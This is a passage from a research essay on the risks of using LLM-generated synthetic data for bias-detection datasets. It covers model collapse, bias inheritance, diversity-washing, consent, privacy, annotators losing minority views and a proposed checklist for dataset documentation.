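The experiment covers one small model, one English dataset and one kind of bias. The team kept the generation settings fixed and didn't filter the biographies, although someone building a dataset normally would filter them. They also report only one figure for each round. A gap that moves from 17.4 to 14.2 and back up to 18.3 probably contains several points of noise, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

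### Why training a detector once is different

A bias detector produces labels, not text, so its mistakes don't become the training data for another round. Its training data also labels biased sentences as biased, whereas a language model trained on the same sentences learns to write more like them.

Researchers can also keep human text in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data was added to real data instead of replacing it. This may not always be enough, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result in which collapse persisted in mixed data.

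A single round can still do harm. In the biography experiment, the first generated round widened the gap by 2.7 to 4.3 points. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, also found harm after one round. They had Llama-3.1-8B generate deliberately biased text and mixed it with real biographies, with the generated text making up 5% to 50% of the training data. At every proportion, the retrained model became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's.

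In a similar experiment with cultural bias, even a small share of biased text in the training data made the model worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia. Performance on less closely related tasks, such as hate-speech detection, generally improved when the share was 10% or 20%. The model learned from the biased text as if it were ordinary text, so these results don't show what happens when the same sentences are correctly labeled. They do suggest that a detector built from a language model may perform worse because of the model's earlier training.

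In a slower loop, a detector might also clean the training text for a new language model, which then writes the examples for the next detector. Any bias that the first detector misses could pass to both. None of these experiments tested this loop.

### Diversity-washing

Adding synthetic examples can make a dataset look more inclusive without fixing what was wrong with it. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this diversity-washing. They take their examples from face recognition, where one of them had built synthetic datasets to test existing systems. Their argument has four steps:

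1. Critics rightly object when a dataset leaves out or misrepresents groups that a system will affect.
2. Synthetic examples come from existing data and their designers' choices, so they inherit the gaps in both.
3. Generating more examples can nevertheless make the group totals look balanced.
4. People tend to treat datasets as ground truth, so the balanced totals answer the criticism and lend legitimacy to a system that may still be biased.

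Microsoft's FaceSynthetics illustrates the second and third steps. It contains 100,000 artificial people derived from 511 face scans, of which only 30 were of Black men and even fewer were of women from several other groups. Changing the hair, clothes and expression produces many images, but the variety in facial structure comes from the few people scanned. A commercial tool returned mostly white faces when asked to randomise race, though it returned equal numbers of men and women.

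Text datasets can have the same fault. SCOPE's many group labels all rest on one American dataset, and KoSBi had only one LGBTQ+ annotator.

The second step is weaker for text, though, because a language model has learned from vastly more sources than 511 scans, and a good prompt can bring out material that a human-made dataset lacks, as SeeGULL's prompts did. But generation can't provide evidence that the people concerned recognise the result.

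### Consent

Whitney and Norman's other argument is that synthetic data lets developers avoid asking people for permission:

1. Consent gives people some control over their data, and regulators can enforce it. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete data they collected deceptively, along with the models trained on it.
2. To enforce such an order, the regulator has to trace a model back to its data and the people who supplied it.
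3. Synthetic data still derives from real people, but each stage of generation makes that history harder to trace.
4. Developers can therefore profit from people's data without their agreement, which gives more power to whoever generates the data.

The argument applies most clearly to faces, because a photograph identifies someone, while a generated sentence about women drivers usually doesn't. Even so, more than half of PersonaHate's personas are based on real 4chan posts, and the people who wrote those posts would have trouble finding out about this use, let alone objecting to it.

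Mined text often raises consent problems too, since researchers who collect tweets or YouTube comments seldom have the writers' explicit permission. IBM faced a lawsuit over Diversity in Faces, a dataset of publicly available photographs, because it hadn't obtained written consent. The consent argument is therefore a reason to prefer text from volunteers, but not to prefer mined text to generated text.

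Whitney and Norman don't reject synthetic data altogether. They suggest that communities generate data about themselves, for their own purposes, and that developers record where all their data comes from. Using the Lucknow workshop's sentences as seeds would partly follow these suggestions if the women who wrote them agreed and had a say in the result.

### Privacy and annotators' welfare

Generated text may also protect people's privacy. In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) suggest that platforms could share synthetic versions of posts about bullying or self-harm. Outside researchers could then build detectors without seeing anyone's real messages.

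Synthetic data doesn't automatically protect privacy, because a model can reproduce fragments of its training text. Leaks are also hard to measure, since two sentences can reveal the same fact in different words. One test is to plant an invented phrase in the training data and check whether the model repeats it. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result, offers stronger protection, but researchers developed it mainly for tables. Johansson and colleagues add that few online-safety projects have benefited from the privacy of synthetic data, because access to this material is also restricted for other reasons.

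The other claimed benefit is that fewer people have to read disturbing material. Johansson and colleagues suggest that synthetic text could replace the worst originals, so that only trained specialists would have to read them. But a generated insult can be as unpleasant to read as a real one. Labelling KoSBi's generated sentences still took more than 100,000 human judgements, while PersonaHate, which relied on automatic judges, used only about 1,200. In bias datasets, the reduction in exposure therefore comes mainly from automatic labelling, so it is important to know whose opinions the automatic labels reflect.

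### Loss of minority views

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared labels from five language models with those of individual people. They used four datasets on subjective questions, including whether a post is offensive or hateful, and told the models to answer as a variety of crowd workers. They ran each model with five sampling settings to imitate five annotators.

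GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often, and its labels varied less than people's did. One of three people flagged a post saying that any talk of "Russian sources" should extend to "Jewish sources", but GPT-3.5 labeled it acceptable all five times. The model was also sometimes too strict, as when three people rated a remark that life is hard enough without being gay as harmless or possibly offensive, and GPT-3.5 labeled it offensive every time.

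The team then trained a classifier on the models' labels, with a separate output for each simulated annotator. The classifier favoured majority labels even more strongly, and in some cases the minority label disappeared.

This result is partly arithmetic, because a single label can't match both sides of a disagreement. A model that agrees with the majority 80% of the time can agree with the minority at most 20% of the time. Changing the sampling settings is also a poor imitation of asking five people. "Minority" here means whoever was outvoted on a particular text, which could be a member of the targeted group or someone who misread the post.

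In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs agreed more with annotators of a particular gender, race or level of education. They collected 75,223 labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The differences were small. The estimated probabilities of agreement ranged from 46% to 55%, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to another. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, for example, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators themselves was a much better predictor. Brown and colleagues measured it by normalised entropy:

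H = −[sum of p(x) log p(x) over the labels x] / log n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of possible labels. With two labels, H is 0 if all annotators agree, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The models agreed with any given annotator less often when H was higher.

This is the best reply to the objection, but it doesn't contradict Das and colleagues. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women disagree with the majority about a set of posts. A model that always gives the majority label matches the views of 70% of each group, so it shows no gender bias, but it has removed every dissenting opinion.

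The comparison by Brown and colleagues also puts all non-white annotators in one category and averages over texts on many subjects. A model could match Black annotators well on most texts but badly on those about Black people, and the averages might not show it. All the texts were in English.

Models also represent whole populations poorly. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, asked six models 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The models answered as people of different ages, sexes, classes and education levels in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. In 85 of 90 comparisons, a model's average answer differed significantly from the human average.

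With thousands of human answers, even an unimportant difference can be statistically significant, so a second test by Ivetta and colleagues is more useful. They drew random samples of real respondents and checked how often a sample's average was closer to the population average than the synthetic average was.

| People sampled | Human average closer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | more than 86% |
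| 128 | 97.6% |

A model was about as informative as one randomly chosen person. The questions covered living standards, economic policy and democracy, not recognising prejudice, and a population average can hide minority views. Still, the result suggests that a team with money for only a few local annotators should hire them instead of using a model to simulate their answers.

### What dataset documentation should disclose

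Johansson and colleagues recommend that teams explain why existing data was insufficient, define the intended use before generating anything, and record how each synthetic dataset led to the next. Zhang and colleagues' survey of ways to evaluate generated data includes fairness, privacy and provenance among the qualities to check. However, its overview of metrics lists fairness and privacy measures for tabular data but none for text, so a team building a text dataset on bias would have to describe much of this in words.

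For someone to judge the risks in this section, the documentation would need to include at least the following.

| Information | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Model versions, prompts, settings and seeds | Where the themes came from, and whether a model later tested on the data belongs to the same family |
| Share of generated text, and number of generation rounds since the last human text | Risk from repeated training |
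| Number of separate human sources for each group, beside the number of generated examples | Whether a large total rests on a few originals |
| Who chose the groups and themes, who checked the text, where they live and whether they belong to the groups | Whether the people concerned took part |
| Permission from the people behind the seeds or personas, how they can withdraw, and any tests for leaks | Consent and privacy |
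| Every annotator's label, including those for rejected texts | Which opinions the final labels leave out |
| Error rates for each group on human-written text | Whether a detector trained on the data treats groups unequally |

Some of these disclosures conflict with privacy. If KoSBi's team published every label with the annotator's background, readers could pick out every answer from its one LGBTQ+ annotator, and colleagues might work out who that person was. A team could release the labels without personal details and report demographic results only as totals, although totals for very small groups can also identify people.

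Publishing the biased text also carries a risk. Johansson and colleagues describe a researcher who trained a model on 4chan posts and deployed it on the site, where it wrote around 15,000 abusive posts in a day. They recommend sharing harmful synthetic data only with trusted people who have a legitimate need for it. The documentation can remain public so that others can assess the dataset before they ask for access.
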